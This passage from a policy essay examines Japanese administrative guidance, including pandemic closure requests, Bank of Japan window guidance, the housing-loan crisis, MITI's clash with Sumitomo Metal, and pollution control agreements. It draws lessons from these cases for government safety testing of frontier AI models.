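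These gaps matter because real safety testing requires that someone outside the agency and the developer can check the results. The Act protects firms from officials, but it does much less for members of the public who suspect that officials and a firm are too close.

### Pandemic closures: refusal in the open

Most refusals of guidance happen in private, but anyone could see whether a restaurant had closed when asked. During the first state of emergency, in April and May 2020, almost all entertainment venues and restaurants shut. Governors could ask a business to close and, if it refused, "instruct" it to do so. Lawyers understood an instruction to create a duty, but the law set no penalty for ignoring one. Beyond that, governors could only publicize the request or instruction, which could bring the business more customers, as the Tochigi example showed.

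In February 2021, orders backed by fines replaced these instructions. A governor had to consult experts before issuing an order and could now choose whether to announce it. During the emergency from April to September 2021, 17 prefectures issued orders to restaurants, but open refusals continued. One pub owner in Chiba closed at the start of August 2021 and reopened nine days later, saying the business would otherwise go bankrupt. Another pub in the prefecture never stopped serving alcohol, and a patrol commissioned by the prefecture came to the door once.

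By 2021 the restrictions fell almost entirely on restaurants, many of which had already lost a year's trade. Their owners feared bankruptcy more than a fine of 300,000 yen that might never be imposed. Prefectures also paid businesses to comply, so a restaurant's decision depended partly on whether the payment covered its losses. The fines may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many more restaurants would have opened without them.

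The government then looked to other businesses to put pressure on restaurants. On July 8, 2021, Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister in charge of the pandemic response, suggested that banks could urge their restaurant borrowers to comply, and that alcohol suppliers could stop dealing with restaurants that refused. Such pressure from banks might itself have broken competition law. Nishimura withdrew the idea the next day. The episode suggests that Article 32 had done little to change officials' instincts, although public criticism was enough to stop them when the plan was announced at a press conference.

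### American limits on informal pressure

American courts have dealt with informal pressure mainly as a question of free speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the US Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024, the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, had sued Maria Vullo, a former head of New York's financial regulator. After a school shooting in 2018, Vullo sent banks and insurers guidance letters urging them to consider the reputational risks of doing business with the NRA. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to go easy on Lloyd's, the London insurance market, over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

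The Court held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten enforcement to punish or suppress its speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's tone, her power over the recipient, whether the recipient took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing. The NRA's victory had limited practical effect, because in July 2025 an appeals court granted Vullo immunity from damages on the ground that the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

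*Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024) shows how hard it can be to prove that pressure changed anything. Two states and several social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The platforms had their own policies against such posts, and the plaintiffs could not show that the officials, rather than those policies, caused the removals, so the Court did not decide whether the officials had gone too far.

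The American ruling in *Vullo* gives an AI developer less protection than Japan's Article 32 would, which forbids officials to penalise refusal of any guidance. *Vullo* protects speech, and a request to hand over a model for a security test is not obviously aimed at anyone's opinions. A developer would have a stronger case under *Vullo* if officials punished it for criticising them.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made that argument in 2026. The Defense Department had demanded that it accept any lawful military use of its models, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. In March a federal judge in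 San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked these measures because they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute.

The dispute is only indirect evidence about safety requests, because the department wanted fewer restrictions on a model, not more testing. It does show that contracts give the government considerable leverage over a frontier developer, and that a developer may refuse anyway. It also gives other developers reason to wonder what might happen if they refused even a polite request from CAISI.

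### The requests that never reached a court

These cases are a poor sample of guidance as a whole. Most firms that received guidance never contested it, and a firm sues when it has lost a lot and does not mind offending the agency. A bank, which has to deal with its ministry for as long as it stays in business, has more reason to avoid suing than a builder who may need a city's goodwill for only one project. Nakagawa found no substantial ruling on the kind of guidance for which Japan is best known, in which a national ministry asks an industry to follow a policy with no basis in statute. The lack of rulings could reflect willing cooperation, fear, or requests too mild for anyone to mind.

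The courts also had little reason to ask whether the guidance was any good. The Musashino judges had to decide whether a developer had paid freely, so it was irrelevant whether the money had improved the schools. Cases about requests that were too weak are rarer still, because a firm has no reason to sue over being asked to do too little. One exception, the criminal case over tainted blood products that led to the Supreme Court of Japan's *2005 (A) 947* (2008), came only after patients had been harmed. A superficial test of an AI model could also go unchallenged, because the developer and the agency would both be content with it and the people at risk would probably not know it had taken place.

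## Guidance to banks: statistical studies and the housing-loan collapse

Japanese banks almost never challenged their regulators in court, so the best evidence of how they responded to guidance is their loan figures. From 1961 to 1991 the Bank of Japan, the country's central bank, told the largest banks how much they could increase their lending each quarter, a practice called window guidance. No law obliged a bank to comply, but each request was a number, so economists can compare it with how much the bank then lent.

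### How window guidance worked

*Japan's Monetary Policy Transition, 1955-2005* (Rhodes and Yoshino, 2007) describes the "window" as the counter at which a commercial bank lent to its customers. Central bank officials met bankers regularly, reviewed each bank's loans and borrowings, and gave it a quota for lending growth. They focused mainly on the thirteen city banks, large commercial banks with nationwide branches and big corporate customers.

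The Bank of Japan's leverage over city banks was cheap credit. City banks were usually short of funds, and the Bank of Japan's discount rate was lower than the call rate they paid to borrow overnight from other banks. Every city bank therefore wanted more central bank credit than it could get, and the Bank of Japan decided how to ration it. *From Window Guidance to Interbank Rates* (Angrick and Yoshino, 2018) reports that a bank that ignored its quota could expect a smaller quota later and worse terms in its dealings with the central bank. The Ministry of Finance also had leverage, because a bank needed its approval to open a branch.

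The city banks may also have accepted window guidance more easily because it applied to all of them at once. Officials controlled interest rates, so banks competed on size instead of price. A bank that restrained its lending alone would have fallen behind its rivals, but a limit on all thirteen largely preserved their ranking.

### Did the banks comply?

In the 1960s the city banks lent almost exactly as much as the central bank asked. From 1964, when Rhodes and Yoshino's quota figures begin, until about 1970, the banks' loans stayed within one percent of the growth target in every quarter but one.

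Other banks followed their quotas less closely. Regional banks usually had spare funds and lent them to the city banks, so they depended less on the Bank of Japan. This fits the idea that the Bank's leverage produced the compliance. However, the Bank also cared less about the smaller banks. It sometimes gave them no quota, and when it did set one, it tolerated larger departures from it.

Lending that closely matches the quota can also be very weak evidence that banks were following guidance. According to Hoshi, Scharfstein and Singleton (1993), in *Japanese Corporate Investment and Bank of Japan Guidance of Commercial Bank Lending*, the Bank of Japan began in July 1977 basically to accept the lending plans that banks submitted. It imposed strict limits again in 1979, but from 1982 until 1989 it accepted the plans completely. Between 1985 and 1988 the gap between quota and lending was zero,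 because the banks had in effect set their own quotas. This is an extreme case of the watered-down requests that Haley warned about. We can learn whether banks would follow guidance against their wishes only from the periods when it was tight.

Hugh Patrick made an early comparison of this kind for 1957–58, when money was tight. He measured how far city banks' expected lending and actual lending each departed from the Bank of Japan's forecast. The actual departure averaged 83% of the expected one, compared with 153% the year before. Patrick concluded that guidance was very effective. That seems too strong, since most of the departure remained, but the drop from the year before is large.

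By the end of the programme, some of the compliance was fake. A Japanese newspaper reported in November 1990 that the biggest city banks each had about 1 trillion yen in loans that they took off their books at the end of every quarter to appear to have met their quotas. According to Hoshi and colleagues, the Bank of Japan knew about this. It told the banks to halve these "latent loans" by March 1991 and eliminate them by March 1993, so it was willing to tolerate some of them for more than two years. The central bank was checking a single figure on a date everyone knew in advance, which made it easy for banks to prepare. A developer that knows exactly which questions a safety test will include is in a similar position.

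### Did lending simply move elsewhere?

Even if every city bank obeyed, total lending might not have fallen. The economist Akiyoshi Horiuchi argued in 1977 that guidance was useless if it covered only some lenders. If the Bank of Japan makes the city banks lend 100 billion yen less than they had planned, they need to borrow less from other banks, and the call rate falls. Regional banks then earn less by lending to city banks, so they shift towards lending to companies. In Horiuchi's model, this continues until the regional banks' lending to companies has risen by the full 100 billion yen.

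Critics gave two reasons why regional banks would replace only part of the missing loans. When the call rate falls, banks may keep larger idle reserves because they give up less interest by doing so. The Bank of Japan also tended to supply less credit when the call rate was low.

The first statistical tests gave conflicting results. Horiuchi used quarterly data for 1963 to 1975 and found no significant fall in the growth of total lending during periods of tight guidance. Akira Furukawa then used monthly data for 1966 to 1978 and found that banks' idle reserves did respond to the call rate, as the critics' argument required. Horiuchi replied that a few unusual months had produced this result, and that it disappeared when he left them out.

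Insurers could also lend to companies but were outside window guidance. During the squeeze of 1979–80, their lending grew faster while bank lending slowed, so some of the business did move. Hoshi and colleagues used companies' investment to test whether insurers replaced enough bank lending to leave companies unaffected.

To find out, they measured the tightness of guidance indirectly, using the share of industrial loans that came from lenders under guidance. They modelled changes in this share alongside the call rate, inventories and manufacturers' stock of buildings and machines, using quarterly data from the early 1970s to 1989. When the share rose unexpectedly, investment grew faster for about five quarters. If the share had no predictive value for investment, a result this strong would turn up only about 2% of the time. The share is an imperfect measure because the discount rate also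 rose by 5.5 percentage points during the squeeze and hit the city banks hardest. Including the call rate in the model corrects for part of this problem, but probably not all of it.

They also compared 126 manufacturers between 1978 and 1983. Of these, 103 belonged to a *keiretsu*, a group of companies linked by shareholdings and trade, usually with a large bank and an insurer among its members. The other 23 were independent. A company that can borrow freely doesn't have to cut its investment when its own cash runs low. In the squeeze years, an independent company that lost 100 yen of cash flow cut its investment by about 76 yen, compared with 30 yen in other years. Companies in a group made no detectable cut.

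This suggests that guidance did restrict credit, and that this hurt companies without close ties to a bank. The evidence is not very strong, because the study included only 23 independent companies. The effect was also larger in the accounting year that ended in March 1979 than in the following year, even though strict guidance covered only three months of the first year and the effect should have been strongest in the second. Hoshi and colleagues acknowledge that this casts some doubt on whether monetary policy was the cause.

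Later studies used the quotas themselves. In a 1999 paper, Rhodes and Yoshino found high compliance by city banks in the first two decades and signs of weakening in the last years. They also rejected the idea that other lenders had simply replaced the city banks' loans, most clearly for the early period. Angrick and Yoshino collected monthly figures for 1973 to 1991 from newspapers and a bankers' magazine, and found that guidance to city banks strongly affected total bank credit at first, but that the effect faded over time.

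Bank of Japan staff reached a similar view. *Effectiveness of Window Guidance and Financial Environment* (Fukumoto, Higashi and colleagues, 2010) blamed the financial deregulation of the 1980s, which opened up ways of lending that guidance did not reach, and the low discount rate later in that decade. Before deregulation, even large companies could hardly issue bonds. Banks and insurers held 97% of corporate debt in 1970 and 60% in 1990.

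Horiuchi's objection was probably wrong about the 1960s but came closer to being right as borrowers found other sources of money. Window guidance depended on a hold over the large banks and a shortage of other lenders, and deregulation weakened both. In AI, the equivalent of another lender is a capable model from a developer that no government tests.

### The requests to stop lending on land

In the second half of the 1980s, while window guidance was relaxed, banks lent heavily to people buying land, and land prices soared. The Ministry of Finance, which supervised the banks, tried to stop this with its own guidance. *The Japanese Banking Crisis* (Himino, 2021) lists the ministry's requests. Himino headed Japan's financial regulator when the book came out and had been a regulator since the 1980s, so he is well informed but hardly neutral about his old colleagues.

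In April 1986 the ministry asked banks to avoid conduct that might draw criticism for encouraging land speculation. In December it asked them to refrain strictly from financing quick resales. In 1987 it interviewed the most aggressive lenders and told banks to make sure their affiliated finance companies also avoided speculative deals. In October 1989 it required reports on loans to such companies and sent in inspectors. None of these measures noticeably slowed the lending.

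In March 1990, under pressure from the prime minister, the ministry issued a one-page circular in which it asked each bank to keep its loans to the real estate industry from growing faster than its total lending, and to report its lending to property companies, builders and finance companies. Property lending stopped abruptly. Land prices in the six largest cities peaked six months later and by 1997 had fallen to about a quarter of the peak.

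Himino suggests that the last request worked because it covered all loans to the industry and the ministry could check compliance against a number. A bank asked to avoid "speculative" loans could always reply that its own customers were not speculators. Local governments similarly made little use of a 1987 law that let them advise against inappropriate land deals, because it was hard to tell which deals were speculative.

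In Himino's account, a former senior ministry official gave the circular less credit, saying it arrived just as frightened bankers were already retreating from property. Surveys of borrowers partly support this. About six months before the circular, around the time the Bank of Japan began to raise interest rates, property companies reported that banks were becoming stricter. But banks became far stricter with property companies than with manufacturers, which higher interest rates alone would not explain. Most likely the circular, the interest rates and the bankers' own fear reinforced one another.

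A request for "adequate" safety testing is as vague as the ministry's early circulars, and a developer could satisfy it with almost anything. But a precise request can also do harm. The 1990 circular was easy to check and banks followed it, and it helped turn a boom into a crash. The ministry had resisted setting a numerical limit because it seemed a step back towards the controlled economy it was trying to dismantle. Once the limit was in place, the ministry found it hard to remove because the public still wanted land prices to fall. It lifted the limit only in December 1991.

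### The housing-loan companies

The March 1990 circular limited banks' lending to the real estate industry, but it only required them to report their lending to finance companies, which could themselves lend to the industry. The most important of these companies were the seven *jusen*, or housing-loan companies.

Groups of banks had set up the jusen to make home loans. Rhodes and Yoshino say the banks did this partly to get around interest rate controls and window guidance. If so, earlier guidance had helped create the lenders that later guidance failed to restrain. During the boom, the jusen shifted from lending to home buyers to lending to property developers and speculators.

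Unlike banks, which take deposits from the public, the jusen borrowed their money. According to Himino, on average about 30% came from the banks that had founded them, another 30% from other banks, and 40% from agricultural cooperatives. The Ministry of Agriculture supervised the cooperatives, so no single ministry supervised all the lenders. When land prices collapsed, most of the jusen's 13 trillion yen of loans went bad.

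A founding bank might have done better to let its jusen go bankrupt. But the other banks and the cooperatives would have felt betrayed and pulled their money out of the remaining jusen, and the panic could have spread to other finance companies. Himino writes that no banker or regulator had enough information to work out who owed what to whom. So the jusen stayed open with their losses unsettled.

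The way Japan made financial policy helps explain why a settlement took so long. Milhaupt and Miller, in *A Regulatory Cartel Model of Decisionmaking in Japanese Finance*, describe a system in which banks and officials jointly restricted competition and shared the gains. They call it a regulatory cartel, though they do not mean it was illegal. The industry first tried to settle a problem itself, usually through the bankers' association. If that failed, the responsible bureau of the Ministry of Finance brokered a deal. When a problem involved more than one ministry, senior officials negotiated with each other, and politicians stepped in if they could not agree.

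This worked fairly well for quarrels among banks, since the Ministry of Finance could compensate a bank for a loss with a favour elsewhere. In 1986, for example, it persuaded Sumitomo Bank to take over a failing bank, Heiwa Sogo. Sumitomo bore the costs and got Heiwa Sogo's branches in Tokyo, which were valuable because the ministry restricted new ones. Horiuchi, Taylor and Wolff (2000) point out in *Implications of Recent Japanese Legal Reforms* that the rescue protected even the failed bank's shareholders, and that some of its managers kept their seats on the board. The rescue required no public money, but the system left bank customers with high prices and poor service. Deregulation then made such favours less valuable, and banks became harder to persuade.

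The jusen were a much harder case. The losses were too large for a few extra branches to compensate, and any losses the banks did not cover would fall on farmers' cooperatives, which had a different ministry and their own allies in parliament. The dispute escalated until it involved politicians and taxpayers as well as the two ministries. Milhaupt and West (2004), in *The “Jusen Problem”*, date the final struggle over who would pay to between late 1995 and the summer of 1996, around five years after land prices peaked. They see the jusen crisis as a product of the regulatory cartel and as the first of several financial crises in Japan.

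### What officials knew in 1992

The jusen were part of a larger problem, and officials knew roughly how large it was. In April 1992 the Ministry of Finance announced that the 21 largest banks had 7 to 8 trillion yen of loans in arrears, or 2 to 3 trillion after subtracting collateral and guarantees. The announced figures left out the bad loans of affiliated finance companies and loans to borrowers who were paying their interest with new loans from the same bank. They looked manageable because the 21 banks had unrealised gains of 17 trillion yen on their shares and bonds.

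The private estimates, which Himino collected, were much larger.

| Estimate in 1992 | What it covered | Trillion yen |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Japan, private, early in the year | 21 largest banks | 21 |
| Ministry of Finance, published in April | 21 largest banks, loans in arrears only | 7–8 |
| *Financial Times*, May | All financial institutions | 42–53 |
| Ministry of Finance, private, August | Banking system | 50 |
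| Ministry of Finance, published in October | 21 largest banks, loans in arrears only | 12.3 |

For the same 21 banks, the central bank's private estimate was nearly three times the ministry's published figure. Comparing the largest figure with the smallest would exaggerate the concealment, because they cover different institutions. All the private figures were rough, since nobody had reviewed the loans one by one. They were still alarming, because the entire banking sector had only about 30 trillion yen in capital.

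The ministry also influenced what the banks themselves reported. According to a newspaper editorial from May 1992, a few bankers met an official in the ministry's Banking Bureau each spring, and their conversation in effect settled the annual results their bank would publish. The editorial inferred from that year's results that the ministry had told banks to practice forbearance, keeping their troubled finance companies in business with easier terms and new loans and covering the cost gradually out of profits. A senior official told Himino at the time that he advised bankers, "Don't panic. Be patient."

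Himino defends the ministry's choice more persuasively than one might expect. To close or rescue insolvent banks, officials needed new legal powers and tens of trillions of yen, when the government's annual budget, excluding debt payments, was 56 trillion. Parliament would not agree without evidence of a crisis, but publishing that evidence could start one. In 1927, a parliamentary debate on bad loans had revealed how weak the big banks were, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The ministry studied that episode closely in 1992.

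In January 1991, a team at the Bank of Japan concluded that insolvent banks should close, with protection for depositors but not for managers or shareholders. The ministry objected that prices might recover and make the banks solvent again. In August 1992, the governor of the Bank of Japan told the prime minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, that it was time to use public money. Miyazawa said in a speech that he would not shy away from doing so, but the ministry's top civil servant publicly ruled it out, and business leaders also rejected the idea.

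The systemic crisis came in November 1997, seven years after land prices peaked in the big cities. In nine other banking crises in rich countries that Himino examined, the gap was never more than three years. Horiuchi and colleagues think that forbearance made the bad loans worse, because banks that expected a rescue had little reason to be careful. Himino's account explains why officials hesitated in 1992, but it explains the seven-year delay less convincingly. Fear of panic is a reason to keep figures from depositors for a while, but it does not explain why banks should have helped officials decide what to report in the banks' accounts.

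### Retired officials and borrowed staff

The ministry may have been lenient because its officials were too close to the banks. Large banks assigned employees to stay in daily touch with ministry officials of matching rank. Some financial firms also sent staff to work at the regulator for a year or two, and might keep paying their salaries. Smaller firms lacked such links and were more likely to hire retired officials, a practice known as amakudari. According to Milhaupt and Miller, people expected a former official to bring contacts and information, and to make the firm look sound.

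This pattern makes the effect of amakudari difficult to measure. Suppose that banks with a former official on the board had twice as many bad loans as banks without one. The official might have persuaded inspectors to be lenient with the bank. But the ministry might have sent him because the bank was already in trouble and needed a competent manager. Or small banks might have had more bad loans, whoever sat on their boards.

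Comparing each bank before and after the official arrived, and with similar banks that hired no official, would remove the effect of size. The comparison would still not be conclusive, because the ministry may have foreseen trouble before it showed up in the accounts. A better sign of capture would be inspectors treating two equally weak banks differently because only one employed their former boss.

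Amakudari cannot fully explain the ministry's policy, because forbearance covered the largest banks, which relied less on retired officials than smaller firms did. Those banks had other ways to make their views known to the ministry. Even without the promise of a job, officials who spoke to them every day may have come to see the problem as the banks did.

### Inspections and published rules after 1998

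After the 1997 crisis, the government changed both the bank supervisor and its methods. *Dealing with a banking crisis*, a Bank of England article by Nelson and Tanaka, describes how the authorities put public money into banks and set clear standards for disclosing bad loans and setting money aside to cover them. In 1998 a new Financial Supervisory Agency took over bank inspection from the Ministry of Finance, and in 2000 it became the present Financial Services Agency.

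The agency soon showed that it would use its powers. In January 1999 forty inspectors arrived unannounced at the Tokyo offices of Credit Suisse First Boston, which had been selling transactions that helped clients hide their losses. According to Karaki's *Regulation and Compliance in Japanese Financial Institutions*, the agency found that the group had obstructed the inspection, partly by shredding and hiding documents. Six months later it revoked the banking licence of the group's derivatives business.

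Karaki, a compliance lawyer at J.P. Morgan, saw a drawback to the new approach. Under the old system, a Japanese firm would not dare to sell a new product without discussing it with officials first. Foreign firms had relied on their own lawyers and accountants, and many had mistakenly concluded that the transactions were legal. Karaki expected Japanese firms to make similar mistakes now that officials no longer always gave advice beforehand. The drawback is real, because informal guidance can prevent a violation that an inspection only punishes. But an agency can give advice and still inspect, provided that the advice does not become a private agreement to overlook what the inspectors find.

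In 1992 the Ministry of Finance had largely met the first two of the five conditions for real safety testing, because it had access to the banks and enough skill to see that the published figures were far too low. Its independence was doubtful, given those meetings each spring. It failed on disclosure, because it published a narrow figure and kept the larger one private, and on consequences, because it let weak banks carry on much as before. More access would not have helped much, since officials already knew enough to be alarmed.

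## Guidance to manufacturers: cartels, pollution agreements and inspections

Scholars still disagree about whether Japan's industry ministry, MITI, had much effect on manufacturers. Japanese cities and prefectures had less prestige and fewer staff than MITI, but they have a better claim to success because, from the 1960s, they persuaded thousands of factories to sign agreements to cut pollution.

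### Johnson's case for the ministry

Chalmers Johnson believed that MITI's policies sped up Japan's growth and gave it direction. His main evidence was how quickly the country moved into heavy industry. Between the early 1950s and the early 1960s, textiles fell from about 30% of Japan's exports to 8%, while machinery rose from 14% to 39%. Johnson wrote that virtually all Japanese analysts, including some deeply hostile to MITI, thought the government had caused this shift. He also cited a comparison with France, Germany and Italy, which shared some or all of Japan's early advantages but whose governments intervened much less.

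Johnson admitted he could not prove that any given industry would have failed without the government's help. He thought researchers could instead compare an industry's actual growth with an estimate of its growth without government policy, as one Japanese scholar had done for cars. But this method measures the combined effect of guidance, tariffs, import quotas, cheap loans and tax breaks, so it cannot show how much guidance contributed, if anything.

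It is also hard to tell whether MITI was leading industry or following it. Requests from the industry led MITI to adopt its 1965 and 1967 plans for moving ammonia production from coal to petroleum, although the plans look like an example of a ministry steering an industry.

Firms sometimes revolted against MITI. Johnson thought these revolts were sensational but rare. The most famous, by the steelmaker Sumitomo Metal, became the standard example of what happened to a firm that refused to comply.

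### The clash with Sumitomo Metal

In early 1965 demand for steel was weak, and Japan's six largest steelmakers discussed a joint cut in output. On July 12 their presidents agreed to limit production that summer to 90% of the rate from the previous October through March. Sumitomo had invested heavily in new equipment and exported more than its rivals, so it wanted the quotas to exclude exports. It accepted the cut as a temporary emergency measure.

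By November the other companies had still not agreed to exclude exports, and Sumitomo announced that it would stop cooperating. MITI told Sumitomo to keep to its quota. On November 19 Shigeru Sahashi, the ministry's top civil servant, said MITI would use its control over imports to limit the company's supply of coking coal, which steelmakers need for their blast furnaces. Sumitomo replied that it would sue if MITI punished it.

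Most Western scholars later wrote that Sumitomo gave in. In an influential 1987 book, Frank Upham described how the other steelmakers shunned the company until its president visited each of them and promised to cooperate. Johnson also thought MITI had won, although he noted that Sumitomo obtained a larger export quota.

Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, concluded from newspapers of the time that Sumitomo had won. MITI never carried out its threat, and gave the company all the coal it needed to produce its quota. Sumitomo wanted to make about 10% more steel than its quota, and its two-month coal reserve could cover the difference for twenty months. To run down that reserve in six months, MITI would have had to cut the company's coal by a third. Sumitomo said it would respond to such a cut by importing pig iron, which needed no permission.

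The two sides settled in January 1966. Sumitomo had exceeded its quota for the last quarter of 1965 by 88,000 tons, of which it had exported 55,000. The industry ignored the exports and took only the other 33,000 tons off the company's next quota. That August, with demand recovering, Sumitomo announced that it would not follow any limits after September, and MITI ended the limits within a week.

Miwa and Ramseyer are right that Sumitomo got the main thing it wanted, but the company also accepted a smaller quota to make up for the extra steel it had sold at home. The settlement was therefore a compromise that favoured Sumitomo. This fits Haley's view that ministries obtained agreement by changing what they asked for. According to Miwa and Ramseyer, Haley was one of only two Western scholars who had reported the outcome correctly.

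The steelmakers had themselves designed the production cuts that MITI requested. A private agreement could have exposed them to prosecution and would not have bound anyone, so they took the plan to MITI, hoping that its endorsement would solve both problems. The five companies that complied were therefore following their own plan, and the only company that disliked the plan did not follow it. AI developers could likewise write a testing standard that suited them and ask an agency to recommend it. Their compliance would then make the agency look more influential than it was.

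### Was the ministry's power a legend?

Miwa and Ramseyer make a much larger claim, that Japanese officials never had an interventionist policy to enforce. Voters kept electing conservative politicians who did not want such a policy and rarely gave officials the means to carry one out. Miwa and Ramseyer assume that few firms will follow an unprofitable instruction unless officials can pay or punish them, and they argue that MITI could seldom do either.

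They use shipping to illustrate the weakness of payments. The industry received more than a third of the state-owned Japan Development Bank's loans in the 1960s, but its fastest-growing company, Sanko Steamship, had stopped taking government loans in the mid-1950s because it disliked the conditions attached. Sanko raised money privately instead, and its market value rose from 3.6 billion yen in 1964 to 514 billion in 1973.

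Miwa and Ramseyer also deny that the government held down interest rates and so left banks to ration credit. If they are right, MITI could not have influenced firms by helping or hindering their loan applications. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the studies of window guidance, which suggest that companies without close bank ties had trouble borrowing when the central bank tightened its quotas.

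MITI's best-known way to punish firms was its control over foreign currency and imports. But by 1963 the government had freed 92% of imports from restrictions, up from 44% in 1960. Even in the 1950s, according to Miwa and Ramseyer, the control was looser than it seemed. The usual example is the cotton industry, the target of MITI's warning in 1952. Miwa and Ramseyer point out that the law made MITI allocate currency by the number of spindles each mill had registered. Mills also resold raw cotton to one another, and hundreds of tiny firms spun thread on unregistered spindles, producing nearly 15% of the industry's output by 1961. The warning may well have frightened the large firms that received it, but MITI evidently could not control the whole industry for long.

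MITI sometimes sought compliance without making threats. During the Sumitomo dispute, the oil refiner Idemitsu was refusing to follow a cartel in its own industry, and the other refiners asked MITI to make it comply. Officials pleaded and negotiated with Idemitsu, and by September 1966 they had abandoned the limits on production.

When MITI did use its trade powers for another purpose, it lost in court. A Japanese group wanted to send industrial equipment to trade fairs in Beijing and Shanghai, but some of it was on a list of goods that the United States and its allies had agreed not to sell to communist countries. MITI refused an export permit. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled the refusal illegal, because the trade law allowed MITI to refuse only for direct economic reasons, which did not include the risk of American retaliation.

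All this is good evidence that a large, confident company could defy MITI in the mid-1960s, but weaker evidence that the ministry never had real power. When a threat works, the firm complies quietly and newspapers have nothing to report, so a search for punishments tends to miss the cases in which MITI had the most influence. Sumitomo could also resist because it had coal in reserve and could replace coal with imported iron. A smaller company in 1955, when most imports still needed permission, might have had neither. Miwa and Ramseyer blame much of the older literature on the Marxists who then dominated Japanese social science, but we can't determine what happened to a particular firm from the politics of the scholars who wrote about it.

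### What guided cartels did to prices

Prices are one way to judge the effect of guidance beyond individual disputes. If a ministry persuades a whole industry to produce less, the industry's prices should rise, and usually its profit margins too. Cartels of this kind were common. *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI* describes how, after the American occupation ended in 1952, Japan weakened its new antitrust law through amendments, special statutes and administrative guidance.

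*Evaluating Administrative Guidance and Cartels in Japan (1957-1988)* (Weinstein, 1995) is the main study of cartels and guidance meant to coordinate cuts in sales and capacity and encourage higher prices. According to *Competition in Japan* (Porter and Sakakibara, 2004), it found that prices generally rose only slightly and margins did not change. Firms may have evaded the limits, or the limits may have been too loose to matter. The cartels may also have kept margins from shrinking, since ministries often organised them during slumps. The result therefore depends on how well the study allowed for falling demand.

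Other evidence from Porter and Sakakibara's survey suggests that guidance often failed. A 1992 study found that export cartels were more likely to lower prices and increase sales than to raise prices and reduce sales. In the early 1960s MITI wanted the carmakers to form three groups, each specialising in different products. They refused, and new companies, including Honda, entered the market.

A mid-1980s scheme to replace old looms shows how guidance can appear to succeed while failing. Weaving firms scrapped old looms and installed new ones, but the new looms generally had a higher capacity, so the industry's total capacity grew. Officials who counted only the scrapped looms would have thought the scheme was working.

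Porter and Sakakibara found that the government left most of Japan's successful export industries alone, and that others rejected its guidance. The chemical industry received a lot of guidance and did poorly abroad. This doesn't show that guidance caused the failure, since struggling industries are the most likely to ask for a cartel. A 1996 study found that a disproportionate share of tariff protection, subsidies, tax breaks and government loans from 1955 to 1990 went to slow-growing industries.

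Government-sponsored research consortia made their members' research more productive if the members did not compete directly in the same product market. Frontier AI developers do compete directly, so they are less promising candidates for government-organised cooperation.

### Pollution control agreements

A pollution control agreement is a written deal in which a business promises a local government to limit its pollution. Yokohama's 1964 agreement with a power company became the model for later ones. The company wanted to build a coal-fired station on reclaimed land in the city, and Yokohama had no legal power to limit the station's smoke. But the company needed the city's consent to take over the land, and the city consented in return for promises to control pollution.

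A typical agreement contained four things:

- numerical limits on emissions, often stricter than the national standard;
- a duty to monitor emissions and report the results;
- a right for local officials to enter the site and check;
- publication of the agreement or of the results.

The agreements seem to have worked best on sulphur oxides, the gases that factories and power stations release when they burn coal and heavy oil. Matsuno (2007), in *Pollution control agreements in Japan*, notes that in earlier case studies the agreements reduced these gases more than any other policy instrument did. Matsuno also found in two questionnaire surveys that larger and smaller local governments used the agreements differently. A small town without the engineers that a large city can employ may have to rely on what the company says its boilers can achieve.

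In a 2002 article on why some agreements worked better than others, Eric Welch and Akira Hibiki emphasised bargaining power and reciprocity. Yokohama had both because it controlled something the company needed and could offer it in exchange. A city with nothing to trade would have had to rely on goodwill or public anger.

Mori, in *Development and Environmental Policy under Neo-Corporatism*, reports that foreign observers attributed Japan's rapid clean-up to direct administrative control, technology and local government initiative, while two Japanese committees traced all three to a fierce nationwide movement against pollution. The courts added to the pressure in July 1972, when one held six companies in the industrial city of Yokkaichi liable for residents' asthma and other lung diseases. After that, a factory owner who refused to discuss emissions with the city risked a lawsuit as well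 as bad publicity.

The agreements were therefore voluntary only in a limited sense. *The Roles of Voluntariness and Coercion in Japanese Pollution Control Agreements* examines the bargaining before signature to decide whether they were voluntary at all. Matsuno (2006), in *Effectiveness of Voluntary Instruments in Environmental Policy*, avoids this question by defining a voluntary instrument as one in which the government warns polluters that it will apply another policy if they miss a target by a certain date. Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model uses the same idea.

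It is hard to say how much of the reduction in sulphur the agreements caused. Over the same years, national law became much stricter, companies switched to cleaner fuels, and equipment for removing sulphur improved. The state also subsidised loans for pollution control. *Ecological modernization in Japan* (Elliott and Okubo, 2016) studies these loans and the agreements together, since many of the same factories could benefit from both. The World Bank Institute's *Local Approaches to Environmental Compliance* (2005) lists financial support, available technology, a good economy and community pressure among the conditions for effective local regulation. A poorer town in a recession could get much less from the same agreement.

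Even so, the pollution agreements are the best candidate for a case where informal guidance worked, mainly because outsiders could measure the result. Both sides had signed a document specifying how much sulphur should leave a chimney. A company could falsify its own readings, as vehicle makers later did with their tests, but a city could also put monitors in the streets around the plant. People who lived nearby had a strong interest in what the plant emitted, and many could smell when something was wrong.

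An AI agency could copy much of a pollution agreement. Access to an unreleased model is roughly like the right to enter a factory, and a developer could promise to report its test results. The numerical limit would be harder to copy, because no instrument measures how much a model would help someone build a weapon in the way a monitor measures sulphur. Testers have to design a set of tasks and then argue about what the score means. There is also no equivalent of a monitor in the street until the model is released.

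### Keidanren's plan for carbon dioxide

Accurate measurement is not enough if firms choose their own targets. In 1997 Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, announced a Voluntary Action Plan on the environment, a few months before governments signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The plan aimed to keep carbon dioxide emissions from industry and energy production in 2010 below their 1990 level, and later applied this goal to the average for 2008 to 2012. Each industry association set a target for its members and chose whether to limit total emissions, total energy use, or either of these per unit of output.

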